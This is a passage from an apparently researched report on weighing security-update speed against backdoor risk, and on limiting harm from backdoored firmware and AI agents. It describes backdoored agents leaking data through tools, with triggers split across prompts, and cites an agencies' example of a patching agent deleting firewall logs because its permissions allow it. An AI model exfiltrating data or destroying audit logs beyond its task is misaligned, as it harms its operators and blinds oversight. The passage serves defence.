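The directive bases patching deadlines on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how much control it would give them. A flaw that meets at least three of these conditions must be patched within three days, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks. Tod Beardsley, who used to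 run CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet the three-day deadline.

Most updates can wait longer than the three-day deadline. At one agency that CISA studied, only 1 per cent of vulnerabilities fell under that deadline, and more than 60 per cent could wait for the next system update. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that the median time to fully fix known exploited vulnerabilities had risen to 43 days. A customer that normally takes that long could fit in a week of content checks without delaying installation, as long as it starts them when the update comes out.

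The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends updating by default. The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* reports that the centre's 2024 guidance allowed five days to update internet-facing systems and a week for operating systems and applications, and recommended testing updates and considering a phased rollout. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* reports that the centre repeated its advice to update by default in 2026, with exceptions for safety-critical systems.

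A customer can roughly compare the risk of a backdoor with the risk of delaying the update. Let H be the harm from a backdoor and V the harm from an attack on the old vulnerability. If the update contains a backdoor with probability p and checking detects it with probability d, checking prevents an expected harm of p × d × H. If attackers have a probability r of exploiting the vulnerability each day, waiting t days adds an expected harm of about r × t × V. With p = 0.001, d = 0.439, H = V and a three-day wait, the two expected harms are equal when r is about 0.00015, or 1 in 6,800 per day.

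If attackers are already exploiting a flaw in machines that face the internet, the daily risk is probably far higher than that, and the customer should install the update first and examine it afterwards. The risk may well be lower for accelerator firmware in a closed data centre, if an attacker would first have to break into the host. If a backdoor would do ten times as much harm as the old vulnerability, waiting is worthwhile up to a daily risk of about 1 in 680. New model weights often fix no urgent security flaw, so the customer can usually finish testing them before installing them.

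The customer may also be able to reduce the risk without installing the update. According to Satter's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (2026), US agencies can meet the deadline by disabling the vulnerable equipment or removing it from the internet. Disconnecting a machine for a few days may do less harm than installing a firmware update that can't be undone.

### Limiting the damage from a missed backdoor

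Restrictions on what a device or model can reach still work when every test has missed the backdoor. If accelerators can connect only to the servers they need, a firmware backdoor can't send data directly to an outsider. The IOMMU can keep the backdoor from reading other programs' secrets in the host's memory. But the firmware handles the customer's model and data on the card, so it could corrupt results or leak information through a permitted connection.

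Tool permissions likewise limit what a backdoored AI agent can do. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) examines backdoored agents that send data out through their tools, and cites work in which attackers split a trigger across several parts of a prompt. Such triggers would be difficult to filter out of the input. Restricting permissions is more dependable because an agent can't upload credentials it has no permission to read.

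In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. One of their examples is an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. When an insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. A backdoored model could do the same without the insider's request. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts, since an attacker could exploit an outdated approval.

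Limits on data transfer protect model weights much better than encryption keys. At 1 megabyte a day, copying a 600-gigabyte model would take more than 1,600 years, but a stolen key would fit in a single short message. The customer therefore has to keep keys completely out of the agent's reach. Permissions also do little to stop a payload that looks like normal work, such as a security flaw in code the agent was asked to write, so someone still has to review that code before it runs.

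If restrictions cut the harm from a backdoor by 90 per cent, they lower the expected loss as much as a check that finds 90 per cent of backdoors. For a customer whose scanner may be unable to detect half of them, tighter permissions could easily be a better use of money than a second scanner.
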